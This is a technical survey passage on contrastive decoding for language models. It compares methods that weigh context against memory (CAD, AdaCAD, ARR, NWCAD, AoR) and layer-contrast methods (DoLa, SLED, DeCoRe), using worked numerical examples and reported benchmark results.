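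CoCoA's released program differs from its formula. Jiang and colleagues report that the program adds a separate contrast term with a weight of 1 and fixes λ at 0.5 by default. This gives τ = 1.5 at every token, which is CAD at α = 0.5, and none of the three signals affects it. Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA beats AdaCAD by up to 9.2 points on average in question answering, but in Jiang and colleagues' tests it scored below AdaCAD on average for all four base models. If the published gains came from the default program, they are evidence for a milder fixed contrast and provide little evidence about whether adapting the contrast helps.

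### Predicting conflict from attention

The strength of the contrast can also depend on more than the output probabilities at a single token. For questions with several documents, *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives more influence to the documents it estimates to be useful at the current step. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* presents a method, DCRD, that checks the network's internals for signs that the model is not using its context.

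It uses attention weights, which show how much each part of the network, called an attention head, draws on each earlier token. For every head, DCRD computes the average weight on the context tokens, a_c, and on the tokens of the answer, a_o, and then the score

S = a_o / (a_c + a_o)

A small classifier, a neural network with a single layer, takes the scores from all heads in all layers and predicts whether there is a conflict. If it predicts none, the model answers by ordinary greedy decoding. If it predicts one, the decoder uses CAD's formula with

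α′ = α / (1 + λŝ)

where ŝ is the average of S over all heads, and both α and λ are set to 1. Since ŝ lies between 0 and 1, α′ lies between 0.5 and 1. In the original Argentina example, every strength in that range gives "Three", so the outcome would depend entirely on the classifier. This could repair the under-correction in AdaCAD, because neglect of the page would count as evidence of conflict.

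The formula for α′ is inconsistent with its stated purpose. The paper calls S "contextual fidelity", and the contrast is meant to weaken as the model relies more on its context. As printed, however, S rises when the heads draw more on the answer and less on the context, so the contrast weakens as the model neglects the context. The classifier can correct for this by learning which way the scores run, but the formula is fixed. The damage is limited because α′ never falls below 0.5.

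The experiments used four open-weight models and six question sets, and GPT-4o judged the answers. One set, ConflictKG, was new and contains 4,466 items based on facts in the Wikidata database. For the conflicting items, the researchers replaced the answer with a similar entity of the same type and had a language model write a passage around it. Such a passage reads more naturally than one with only a name swapped.

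Averaged over the six sets, DCRD scored between 66 and 77 per cent, depending on the model, against 57 to 68 for ordinary decoding. It beat AdaCAD by three to seven points on every model. DCRD came first in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and question set and tied in one. AdaCAD was ahead on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD with Mistral 7B, and ordinary decoding was ahead on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B. When the researchers added 30 per cent noisy passages to ConflictKG, DCRD lost 0.1 points and CAD lost 3.4.

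Most of DCRD's advantage over CAD seems to come from deciding whether to use contrast at all. On ConflictKG with Llama 2 7B, CAD scored 77.5. Applying DCRD's variable strength to every question raised this to 78.6, and adding the classifier raised it to 81.1. The classifier was right 84.7 per cent of the time, and replacing its predictions with random ones lowered the score to 71.5, below plain CAD.

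DCRD also has an advantage over CAD, COIECD and AdaCAD in the main results because its classifier learns from labelled examples drawn from the same source as the test questions. When the researchers trained it on NQ-Swap and tested it on ConflictKG, the score fell from 81.1 to 76.9, slightly below CAD's. Swapping the two datasets lowered the NQ-Swap score from 54.2 to 49.9, still above CAD's 47.5. DCRD took 0.96 seconds per question on a sample from NQ-Swap, about twice as long as CAD or AdaCAD, while COIECD took 2.4 seconds.

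A better conflict detector can still do harm when the passage is wrong. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.05 from memory, and a misleading passage swaps the two. The divergence is then about 0.67, so AdaCAD applies about two thirds of CAD's full strength in favour of "Lyon". When Jiang and colleagues tested CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA on the Paris question, all four answered "Lyon".

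## Source selection: deciding at each word whether to follow the context

CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA's released program either leave a prediction where ordinary decoding puts it or push it further towards the context. They never move it back towards memory, so none of them could recover "Paris" once the misleading passage had put "Lyon" ahead. Jiang and colleagues argue that the question is which source to trust, rather than how much to amplify the context. They call the earlier methods context-aware and their own approach conflict-aware. A conflict-aware decoder must be able to move a prediction back towards memory, or further towards the context than ordinary decoding does, and it must choose the direction at each token using only the two distributions.

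### One formula for the earlier methods

The argument starts from a formula that covers most contrastive methods. Let p₀(y) be a token's probability without the context and p_c(y) its probability with the context. Then

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−τ) × p_c(y)^τ

Here τ is the mixing exponent. Setting it to 0 gives memory alone, setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding, and values in between interpolate between them. Above 1, the exponent on p₀ is negative, so the formula divides by the memory's probability and extrapolates beyond the with-context distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this the power family. The earlier methods differ in the value of τ they use.

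| Method | τ |
|---|---|
| CAD | 1 + α |
| AdaCAD | 1 + Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| COIECD at α = 1 | 1 for one group of tokens, 2 for the other |
| CoCoA, published formula | between 0 and 1 |
| CoCoA, released program | 1.5 by default |
| DCRD | 1 if its classifier predicts no conflict, otherwise 1.5 to 2 |

The claim that all existing methods belong to the family is slightly too strong. COIECD uses two values of τ within a single step, so its output joins parts of two members of the family. ConfCD, which Jiang and colleagues do not discuss, falls outside the family because it needs a third distribution, from an irrelevant passage. DCRD, the method of *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, does make a choice, but only once per question, and its τ never goes below 1.

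An earlier method, CK-PLUG, does go below 1. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), which introduced it, argues that whoever deploys a model should be able to turn its reliance on memory up or down. An outdated model with a professional document library calls for more weight on the context, and a model with noisy or hostile search results calls for more weight on memory. CK-PLUG acts only when the context has raised the entropy of the next-token distribution, which it treats as a sign of conflict. It then scores each token by

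α log p₀(y) + (1 − α) [log p_c(y) − log p₀(y)]

Here α is the weight on memory, not the contrast strength. Collecting the terms shows that greedy decoding picks the same token as the power family at τ = (1 − α) / α, apart from a filter on which tokens can be chosen. Setting α to 0.5 therefore gives ordinary decoding, setting it to 1 uses memory alone, and τ grows without limit as α approaches 0. The published results fit the 0.5 case, since Mistral 7B scored exactly the same on altered Natural Questions passages at that setting as without CK-PLUG.

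CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets α to the with-context entropy divided by the sum of the two entropies. In the power family, this makes τ the no-context entropy divided by the with-context entropy. The rule acts only when the with-context entropy is larger, so τ is always below 1 and the automatic mode can only shift the model towards its memory. In the original Argentina example, the page makes "Three" almost as likely as "Two", which raises the entropy from 1.16 to 1.36 bits. CK-PLUG then sets τ to 0.85, which raises the odds in favour of "Two" from 1.25 to 1.46. It thus treats the page as unreliable, although the page had partly corrected the model.

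### What the two optimisation results establish

Jiang and colleagues prove that each half of the family solves an optimisation problem. For interpolation, the problem is to find the distribution q that minimises

KL(q ‖ no-context), subject to KL(q ‖ with-context) ≤ ε

The output should stay as close to memory as it can while ending up within a distance ε of the with-context distribution. If ε is large enough to include memory itself, the answer is memory, and τ is 0. As ε shrinks to 0, τ rises steadily to 1. The proof attaches a price m to the constraint and sets the derivative to zero, which gives

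(1 + m) log q(y) = log p₀(y) + m log p_c(y) + constant

The logarithm of q is therefore a weighted average of the other two logarithms, with τ = m / (1 + m).

Extrapolation solves the trade-off already given for CAD, in which η is the weight on distance from memory. The solution has τ = 1 / (1 − η) and exists only for η below 1. The objective contains an entropy term with weight 1 − η, which keeps the probability spread over several tokens. At η = 1 this term vanishes, and the best q puts all the probability on the token with the highest ratio p_c / p₀, however improbable that token is. This is the same as ranking tokens by the bare difference, which put "NetMessage" first. Extrapolation tends towards this one-token distribution as η approaches 1, whereas interpolation gives a sensible distribution at both ends of its range.

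Jiang and colleagues take the theorems as showing that the power family is the right way to combine the sources. This conclusion depends on the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. If the constrained problem used KL(no-context ‖ q) and KL(with-context ‖ q) instead, the solution would be a plain weighted average of the two probabilities. Neither version has a term for whether a source is correct, so the theorems don't determine which τ to use.

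### Where the preferred token flips

For any two tokens a and b, let ℓ₀ be the logarithm of their odds without the context, log [p₀(a) / p₀(b)], and ℓ_c the same quantity with it. Under the power family the log-odds are

ℓ(τ) = (1 − τ) ℓ₀ + τ ℓ_c

This is a straight line in τ, and unless ℓ₀ and ℓ_c are equal it crosses zero exactly once, at

τ* = ℓ₀ / (ℓ₀ − ℓ_c)

The preference between the two tokens reverses at this threshold. In the Argentina example, with "Three" as a and "Two" as b, ℓ₀ is −1.25 and ℓ_c is −0.22, so τ* is about 1.22. In the table, a is the correct token and b is its rival. The first three rows are the cases Jiang and colleagues analyse.

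| Case | ℓ₀ | ℓ_c | Result as τ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | negative | positive | turns from wrong to right between 0 and 1 |
| Resistance | positive | negative | turns from right to wrong between 0 and 1 |
| Agreement | positive | positive | right from 0 to 1, may turn wrong above 1 |
| Argentina | negative | negative, but closer to zero | wrong from 0 to 1, turns right at 1.22 |

The benchmark that accompanies the theory sorts cases only by which source is right, while the analysis also assumes that the with-context distribution already prefers the right token. The Argentina example, the kind of case CAD was built for, is therefore a correction case under the benchmark's definition but not in the analysis. Such cases may well occur in the benchmark, since ordinary greedy decoding missed 9 to 40 per cent of its correction cases, depending on the model. Some of those misses,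 though, will be right answers with extra words attached.

If that assumption always held, no decoder would need extrapolation, because a τ of 1 would get every correction case right, a τ of 0 would get every resistance case right, and either would work for agreement cases. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless state, when designing a decoder, that correction needs extrapolation, and they cite the same result that places the flip between 0 and 1. The only reason to set τ above 1 is the situation in the table's last row, which their analysis leaves out.

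They are also too optimistic in writing that any reversal in agreement cases lies far above 1. The threshold is 1.05 for the old page that mentions two wins and three lost finals.

### Adaptive Regime Routing

The decoder that Jiang and colleagues propose is called Adaptive Regime Routing, or ARR. At each token it takes three steps:

1. Compare the highest probability in the with-context distribution with the highest in the no-context distribution.
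2. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence s between the two distributions, in bits.
3. Set τ = 1 + s if the context's maximum is higher, and τ = 1 − s otherwise.

When the maximum is higher with the context than without it, ARR is identical to AdaCAD. Otherwise, it moves the same distance in the opposite direction. ARR compares the maxima because divergence grows with any disagreement, whichever source is right. Jiang and colleagues reason that a higher maximum with the context means the document has produced a concentrated prediction, as they expect in correction cases.

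In the original Argentina example, the maximum probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when the model reads the page, so ARR sets τ to 0.96. "Two" stays ahead, and the odds in its favour rise from 1.25 to 1.30, whereas AdaCAD lowered them to 1.20. ARR therefore favours an outdated memory when the model is confident in it and the page leaves the model uncertain. When memory is vague, ARR can still correct the answer as CAD does. Suppose that without the page the model gives "Two" 0.40 and "Three" 0.10, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens, and that with the page it gives them 0.46 and 0.44. The maximum has risen, so τ is 1.19, which is above the 1.03 needed for "Three" to overtake "Two".

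ARR switches abruptly between favouring memory and favouring context. In the capital of France example, memory gives "Paris" 0.90 and "Lyon" 0.05. If the misleading passage raises "Lyon" to 0.88 and lowers "Paris" to 0.07, ARR sets τ to 0.37 and favours "Paris" by 2.4 to 1. If the passage instead raises "Lyon" to 0.92 and lowers "Paris" to 0.03, ARR sets τ to 1.71 and favours "Lyon" by more than 2,000 to 1.

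Even when ARR shifts the model in the right direction, the shift may be too small. Suppose memory gives "Paris" 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.20, and the passage changes these to 0.20 and 0.55. The highest probability has fallen, so ARR shifts towards memory. But the divergence is only 0.14, so τ is 0.86, well above the threshold of 0.52, and the answer is still "Lyon". AdaCAD has the same weakness when shifting towards the context.

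Mixing can also produce an answer that neither source supports. Suppose memory gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60, "Marseille" 0.30 and "Lyon" 0.01, and the passage swaps the values for "Paris" and "Lyon". Both distributions have the same maximum probability, so ARR falls back to a τ of about 0.46. "Marseille", the second choice in both distributions, then becomes more than three times as likely as "Paris" or "Lyon".

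Jiang and colleagues conclude from an ablation that direction matters more than strength. When they replaced the divergence that sets the strength with a constant 0.5, Qwen2.5 7B got 59.9 per cent of answers exactly right across the three kinds of case, compared with 63.3 per cent for standard ARR and 58.8 per cent for ordinary decoding. Fixing the strength therefore removed most of ARR's overall advantage on that model.

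### No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* addresses neutral regression, a narrower problem than wrong passages, in which a model answers correctly without context but incorrectly when given an uninformative one. In one example, a model correctly answered without context that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979. When it was given a passage mentioning a major announcement in 1978, ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all changed the answer to "1978".

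The method, NWCAD, uses the margin of a distribution, meaning the gap between its two highest probabilities, as a measure of how decisive it is. At each token it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most 0.3 and the no-context margin is at least 0.30, use the no-context logits.
2. If the with-context margin is at least 0.05, use the with-context logits.
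3. Otherwise, use a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

To save computation, NWCAD calculates the divergence over the 50 most probable tokens from each run. In a check on 784 generated tokens, this shortcut changed none of the decisions.

In the power family, the first two rules correspond to τ = 0 and τ = 1, so NWCAD mostly uses one source outright and avoids compromises such as "Marseille". The third rule applied to 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, and removing it made little difference on a small sample. On the altered passages of NQ-Swap, NWCAD took 60 per cent of tokens from the context and 38 per cent from memory. The sources probably agree on many of the tokens taken from memory, such as the rest of a name once the model has written its beginning.

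The third rule applies only when the top two candidates are close in both distributions, or when the distributions differ substantially. If "Two" and "Three" have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35 without the page and 0.42 and 0.40 with it, neither margin is large enough for the first two rules to apply. NWCAD then outputs "Three" if its contrastive method is CAD at α = 1.

The original Argentina example does not reach that step. The divergence is 0.04 and the no-context margin is 0.50, so NWCAD ignores the page and answers "Two". Low divergence and a high no-context margin could occur either because the page had nothing to add or because the model failed to use it.

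The table compares the two methods on this example and four other invented cases. Each pair of figures gives the probabilities of "Two" and "Three". The new page reports three victories, and the old page reports two victories and three lost finals.

| Page and its effect | Without page | With page | Ordinary decoding | ARR | NWCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page, small effect | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.40 | "Two", wrong | τ = 0.96: "Two", wrong | memory: "Two", wrong |
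| New page, moderate effect | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.55 | "Three", right | τ = 0.95: "Three", right | memory: "Two", wrong |
| New page, large effect | 0.70 / 0.20 | 0.03 / 0.95 | "Three", right | τ = 1.49: "Three", right | context: "Three", right |
| New page, firm memory | 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.48 | "Two", wrong | τ = 0.78: "Two", wrong | memory: "Two", wrong |
| Old page | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.45 | "Two", right | τ = 0.88: "Two", right | memory: "Two", right |

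With the moderate effect, NWCAD undoes a correction that ordinary decoding would have made, because its first rule does not require the two distributions to have the same most likely word. This is presumably also why it kept "January 1, 1979" when every other method with access to the passage switched to "1978".

The last two rows are harder because their probabilities are similar but the right answer is "Three" in one and "Two" in the other. AdaCAD answers "Three" in both, while ARR and NWCAD answer "Two" in both.

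### What "no worse" guarantees

When NWCAD's first rule applies, the decoder uses the no-context logits unchanged, so greedy decoding is guaranteed to pick the token it would have picked without the document, given the same partial answer. If the rule applies at every token, the whole answer is identical to the model's answer without the document. CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA lack this guarantee because they adjust the logits whenever the distributions differ.

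The guarantee ends at the first token that the rule does not cover. If the context changes a word there, the no-context run continues from the changed text and may well differ from the original answer. The guarantee also preserves wrong answers, as "Two" shows. It does not protect against a misleading passage that has a strong effect. When the passage swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon", the divergence of 0.67 makes NWCAD follow the context, where the margin is 0.85, and it answers "Lyon".

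*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* limits the claim to greedy decoding. Under sampling, the copied probabilities are unchanged, but two random draws from them can differ. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested NWCAD with sampling and found average scores within 0.3 points of those from plain sampling with the passage.

### Information from outside the two distributions

Pham Van and Tran use Bayes' rule to set out what a choice between conflicting sources requires. Of two conflicting answers at most one is right, and

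log-odds that the context is right and not memory = prior + evidence

The prior depends on how often each source is right when the two conflict in a particular deployment. The evidence depends on how much more likely the observed signal is when the context is right than when memory is right. Suppose the context is right in 90 per cent of conflicts and memory in 5 per cent, which gives prior odds of 18 to 1 for the context. A signal that favours memory by 3 to 1 reduces those odds to 6 to 1, so the context is still more likely to be right.

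They prove that a divergence gives no evidence about which source is right if its values are distributed the same way in either case. The Jensen-Shannon divergence may meet this condition because it stays the same when the two distributions are swapped. This symmetry does not guarantee it, however, since wrong documents as a group might change a model's predictions more, or less, than right ones do.

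ARR's comparison of maxima is an asymmetric signal, so it could provide evidence, but ARR has no setting for a prior. NWCAD's thresholds partly and indirectly set one. In a version with only the first rule, raising the divergence limit from 0.3 to 0.5 meant that 94 per cent of right answers survived a distracting passage, up from 88 per cent, but a helpful passage corrected only 45 per cent of errors, down from 83 per cent. Pham Van and Tran make the prior an explicit setting in their system, which has the model write down what it knows as separate notes. The system keeps an answer from each source and abstains unless one is more likely than not to be right.

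Lee and colleagues wait until the model has written a complete answer, then check it against the passage itself. Their procedure, Accept-or-Repair (AoR), samples an answer normally and keeps it if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, AoR samples a second answer without the passage to see what the model produces from memory, then tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding. It rejects a replacement that repeats the answer from memory if that answer is missing from the passage.

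AoR is meant to make the model follow its passage, so it keeps "Lyon". It handles the original Argentina example better than ARR or NWCAD. If the page lists only the years of the three victories, "Two" fails the check, CAD proposes "Three", and the procedure does not return to "Two". But AoR checks only whether a word occurs in the passage. On the old page, Argentina "won twice and lost three finals". This contains "three" but not "two", so if CAD proposes "Three", AoR accepts it in place of the right answer, "Two".

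## Layer contrast: amplifying what forms late inside the model

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) needs only the question, unlike the decoders described so far for handling knowledge conflicts, which also need a document. Chuang and colleagues designed it to make models more accurate when they answer from memory. It compares the model's final prediction with a rough one from partway through the same run, and amplifies what changed between them.

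### Reading a prediction from an unfinished layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA 7B. Each layer updates the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. After the last layer, the vocabulary head converts the hidden state into logits. Early exit applies the same head to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives the next-token distribution the model would have if the network ended there. This distribution can be meaningful even though training fitted the head only to the last layer, because the hidden state changes gradually, with each layer adding to it instead of replacing it.

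Chuang and colleagues used early exit to read LLaMA 7B's next-token predictions at intermediate layers as it named the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. For function words such as "was", and words copied from the question, such as "Nobel Prize", the predictions hardly changed after the middle layers. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", they were still changing in the last few layers. The pattern was similar across 3,250 examples from a dataset of labelled names. For 59 per cent of the tokens in names, the even-numbered layer whose prediction differed most from the last layer's was among layers 20 to 30, compared with 22 per cent for other tokens.

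They infer that the later layers add factual knowledge. In their illustration, "Seattle" has about the same probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the later layers.

### DoLa step by step

Before generation, Chuang and colleagues divide the layers into two to four groups and use validation data to pick one group for each task. The even-numbered layers in that group are the candidates. At each token, DoLa then takes these steps:

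1. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the last layer's distribution, q_N, and that of each candidate. Select the layer M that differs most.
2. Apply the plausibility constraint, which removes every token with less than a tenth of the leading token's probability in q_N.
3. Score each remaining token by log q_N(y) − log q_M(y).
4. When generating text, also apply a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Without it, DoLa tended to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning.

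Suppose layer M gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.45 and "Olympia" 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.45 and 0.35. Ordinary greedy decoding selects "Seattle". The ratio of last-layer to layer-M probability is 1 for "Seattle" and 7 for "Olympia", so DoLa selects "Olympia".

Step 3 uses only the difference in log-probabilities, as Li and colleagues did with their expert and amateur models, so tokens that pass the constraint are ranked only by the ratio of their last-layer probability to their layer M probability. Suppose the last layer already favored the right answer, with 0.70 for "Olympia", 0.20 for "Seattle" and 0.08 for "Tacoma", and layer M gave them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.004. "Tacoma" just clears the threshold of 0.07, and its ratio of 20 is higher than the 14 for "Olympia". DoLa would therefore choose "Tacoma", even though the last layer made it almost nine times less likely than the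 right answer. CAD's formula keeps the leading log-probability term and, with the same two distributions, would leave "Olympia" ahead at any contrast strength up to about 6.

### The 2023 results

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the original LLaMA models. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and informative. In FACTOR, the model must pick the correct continuation of a passage from four options. StrategyQA and GSM8K both require step-by-step reasoning, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage for ordinary decoding, then for DoLa.

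| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | TruthfulQA: truthful | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.4 → 44.6 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA 33B | 31.7 → 49.1 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
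| LLaMA 65B | 34.8 → 49.2 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The largest gains are on TruthfulQA, but some come from fewer refusals. LLaMA 33B answered "I have no comment" to 38 per cent of the questions under ordinary decoding and to 8 per cent under DoLa. Its answers became more informative but less often truthful. In one of the paper's examples with this model, DoLa corrected the signing date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 2, 1776. In another, it replaced a refusal with the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide.

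On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the result depends heavily on the scoring. LLaMA 7B rose from 40.6 to 63.8 on the measure that considers all the true and false answers together, but only to 52.2, half the gain, when the final softmax was kept. On the stricter measure, which counts only whether the top-ranked answer is true, the 7B model gained 6.6 points, while the three larger models changed by between −1.2 and +0.6.

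Another control weakens the explanation that DoLa works by isolating facts that form in late layers. Chuang and colleagues subtracted layer 0, the word embedding, which represents the latest token before any layer has processed the text and so contains nothing of the question's meaning. LLaMA 7B still scored 61.7 on the more lenient measure, almost as high as with DoLa. On this test, at least, most of the gain does not depend on finding the layer just before the facts appear.

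The evidence for choosing a new layer at each token is also mixed. A fixed layer picked on validation data did slightly better than DoLa in most of the multiple-choice tests, though DoLa did better on StrategyQA at all four sizes. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, point to a paradox in DoLa's results that they also found in their own tests. LLaMA 2 7B performed worse when all the layers were candidates than when only the lower half were, even though a wider range should help if the most divergent layer is the best one to subtract.

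### Methods that use the early layers differently

SLED, which stands for self logits evolution decoding, compares the last layer with all the earlier ones. For each early layer, it looks at how the logits changed between there and the end, and gives the most weight to the tokens that this change favoured most directly. Averaging over the layers gives an estimate m(y) of what the model "knows". With the softmax temperature at 1, SLED then adjusts each leading token's final logit:

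new z(y) = z(y) − α [p(y) − m(y)]

A token's logit rises if the estimate gives the token more probability than the output does. Since p and m both lie between 0 and 1, no logit can move by more than α, whereas DoLa's ratio is unbounded. In one example, LLaMA 2 7B Chat had to work out overtime pay at 1.2 times a rate of $10 but wrote "5 x $10 = $50". The estimates from most of the early layers favoured "x 1.2" at that point, and with SLED the model reached the right total.

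Other methods are based on the idea that the last layer may not be the best endpoint. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) extrapolate the probabilities of critical tokens beyond that layer. In *DeLTa*, He, Takase and colleagues (2025) fit a straight line to each token's logits across the layers. They report improvements of up to 4.9 per cent on TruthfulQA and 7.3 per cent on GSM8K.

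### Do the gains hold on newer models?

DoLa brought little or no gain on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested it once with the lower half of the layers as candidates and once with the upper half. The 8B model's share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 44.6 per cent to 43.7 and 43.5 respectively. Its score on TriviaQA without documents stayed within 0.1 points of 56.6. Using the lower layers also made little difference to the 70B model, but with the upper ones its TruthfulQA score fell from 66.5 to 47.4 because many more answers were uninformative.

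In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B on five sets of factual questions. DoLa beat ordinary decoding in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. On FreshQA, which includes questions about recent facts, DoLa lowered Llama's score from 30.0 to 16.8 per cent under strict marking. On TriviaQA, Llama's exact-match score rose from 35.7 to 47.3, but its F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap, fell from 54.6 to 49.4, so the change may partly reflect how the model phrased its answers.

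Newer variants did somewhat better in the same test, with SLED beating ordinary decoding in 4 combinations and ActLCD, a later layer-contrast method, in 8. The paper that introduced ActLCD, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), reports that SLED needed an update and a new search for settings before it worked with recent models. Gema and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues were both proposing rival methods, and DoLa might have done better with more tuning. Still, a method that needs tuning for every new model is much less appealing as an easy addition.

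*PruneCD* (2025) offers a likely explanation for DoLa's lack of effect. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the early-exit distributions that DoLa subtracted had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. The highest possible entropy for Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76 nats. If the paper uses nats, the early layer gave nearly every token the same probability. Subtracting the same amount from every log-probability leaves their order unchanged, so DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding. DoLa's selection rule makes this more likely because it chooses the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, and a flat distribution is very far from a confident one. *PruneCD* therefore removes some of the layers and lets the rest run to the end, which gives a weaker prediction that still resembles the full model's.

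A flat early layer cannot explain the large losses that Ryu and colleagues measured. The cause may be the choice of candidate layers, or the repetition penalty if they applied it. Chuang and colleagues found that this penalty lowered reasoning scores under ordinary decoding.

Ryu and colleagues also examined where the models recall facts. They switched off the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that earlier research links to stored facts, in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how far the right answer's log-probability fell. It fell most at layers 12 to 18 in Llama and Qwen and at layers 20 to 26 in Mistral. Facts may therefore enter in the middle of the network and become readable through the vocabulary head only later.

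The same measurement contrasts the intact model with a damaged copy, and it was unusually high more often for invented tokens than for accurate ones. A contrastive decoder would have rewarded those tokens. Ryu and colleagues' method, DESCAPE, penalises very high values and rewards moderate ones. It beat ordinary decoding in 12 of the 15 combinations, although some of its advantage comes from its use of beam search.

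### Layer contrast when context and memory conflict

If the prompt includes a document, both the early and late layers process it, so DoLa amplifies whatever forms late, whether it comes from the document or the model's memory. In the original Argentina example, the last layer gives "Two" a probability of 0.50 and "Three" 0.40. If layer M gave them 0.50 and 0.10, DoLa would choose "Three". But if the model picked up "Three" from the document early and recalled "Two" late, layer M might give them 0.10 and 0.40, and DoLa would choose "Two".

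Chuang and colleagues observed that the model settles early on words it copies, which suggests that DoLa might favour memory over a document that contradicts it. However, those words were copied from a question, not a contradicting document. Gema and colleagues tested such conflicts directly on NQ-Swap, where the right answer is the one in the altered document.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa, lower layers | DoLa, upper layers | CAD |
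|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.6 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 84.7 |

DoLa barely affected whether these models followed the context or their memory. On MemoTrap, which uses proverbs with changed endings, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. These results rule out DoLa strongly biasing the two tested models towards memory. But if the early layers of Llama 3 are as flat as those of Llama 3.1, DoLa had little to subtract, and the tests cannot show which source it would favour in a model where it has a larger effect.

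### Using the model's internals to favour the context

**DeCoRe**, the method that Gema and colleagues propose, subtracts the predictions of a copy of the model that has trouble copying from its input. Certain attention heads, called retrieval heads, do much of the work of copying information from the context. The researchers identify them with a test that hides a fact in a long text, ranking the heads by how often they successfully copy it. They then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. The intact model and the masked copy receive the same prompt, and CAD's formula combines them:

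(1 + α) log p_base(y) − α log p_masked(y)

The strength α equals the entropy of the intact model's distribution, so the contrast is stronger when the model is less certain. If the masked copy answered the Argentina question as the model does without the page, α would be 0.94 (using natural logarithms), and DeCoRe would answer "Three". With the old page, which lists two wins and three lost finals, α would be 0.86 and DeCoRe would again answer "Three", which is wrong there, since entropy reflects how close the two answers are but not which one to prefer.

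With Llama 3 8B, this version of DeCoRe raised NQ-Swap from 60.6 to 66.1 per cent, well short of CAD's 74.2. A masked copy can still make some use of the document, so subtracting its output removes less of the memory's influence. On MemoTrap, DeCoRe raised accuracy from 65.9 to 74.1. Gema and colleagues did not run CAD there because they thought the task had no separate context, although Shi and colleagues had treated the instruction as context. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions without documents, DeCoRe changed the 8B model's scores by less than half a point. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 44.6 to 53.0 per cent with the 8B model but fell from 66.5 to 49.1 with the 70B model.

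**CLeHe** combines context contrast with layer contrast for questions that come with several retrieved documents. In *Entropy-Based Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Qiu, Ou and colleagues (2024) run the model on each document separately and average the log-probabilities, giving more weight to documents that leave the model less uncertain. They then run the model without documents and subtract the prediction from whichever of its later layers is most uncertain, whereas CAD would use the last layer.

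The reason is a milder version of the "NetMessage" problem. The last layer is often overconfident and gives most tokens extremely low probabilities. In one example, the documents make "Washington", "New York" and "Columbia" all plausible. Without the documents, the last layer gives "Columbia" very little probability, so subtracting that layer's scores pushes "Columbia" to the top, even though it is the wrong answer. A less confident layer gives fewer tokens such low probabilities.

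Most of CLeHe's benefit on newer models came from weighting the documents. Averaged over four question sets, the contrast step added 9.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 1.5 for Llama 2 13B, but it lowered Mistral 7B's score by 0.1 and raised Llama 3 8B's by only 0.2. Qiu and colleagues suspect that memory distracts the newer models less. When they put all the documents in one prompt, applying CAD at a strength of 0.25 lowered Llama 3 8B's score on WebQuestions from 50.5 to 46.3 per cent, while subtracting the uncertain layer instead lowered it only to 49.6. The baseline they label DoLa also subtracts a layer from a run without documents, so it does not test the original method.

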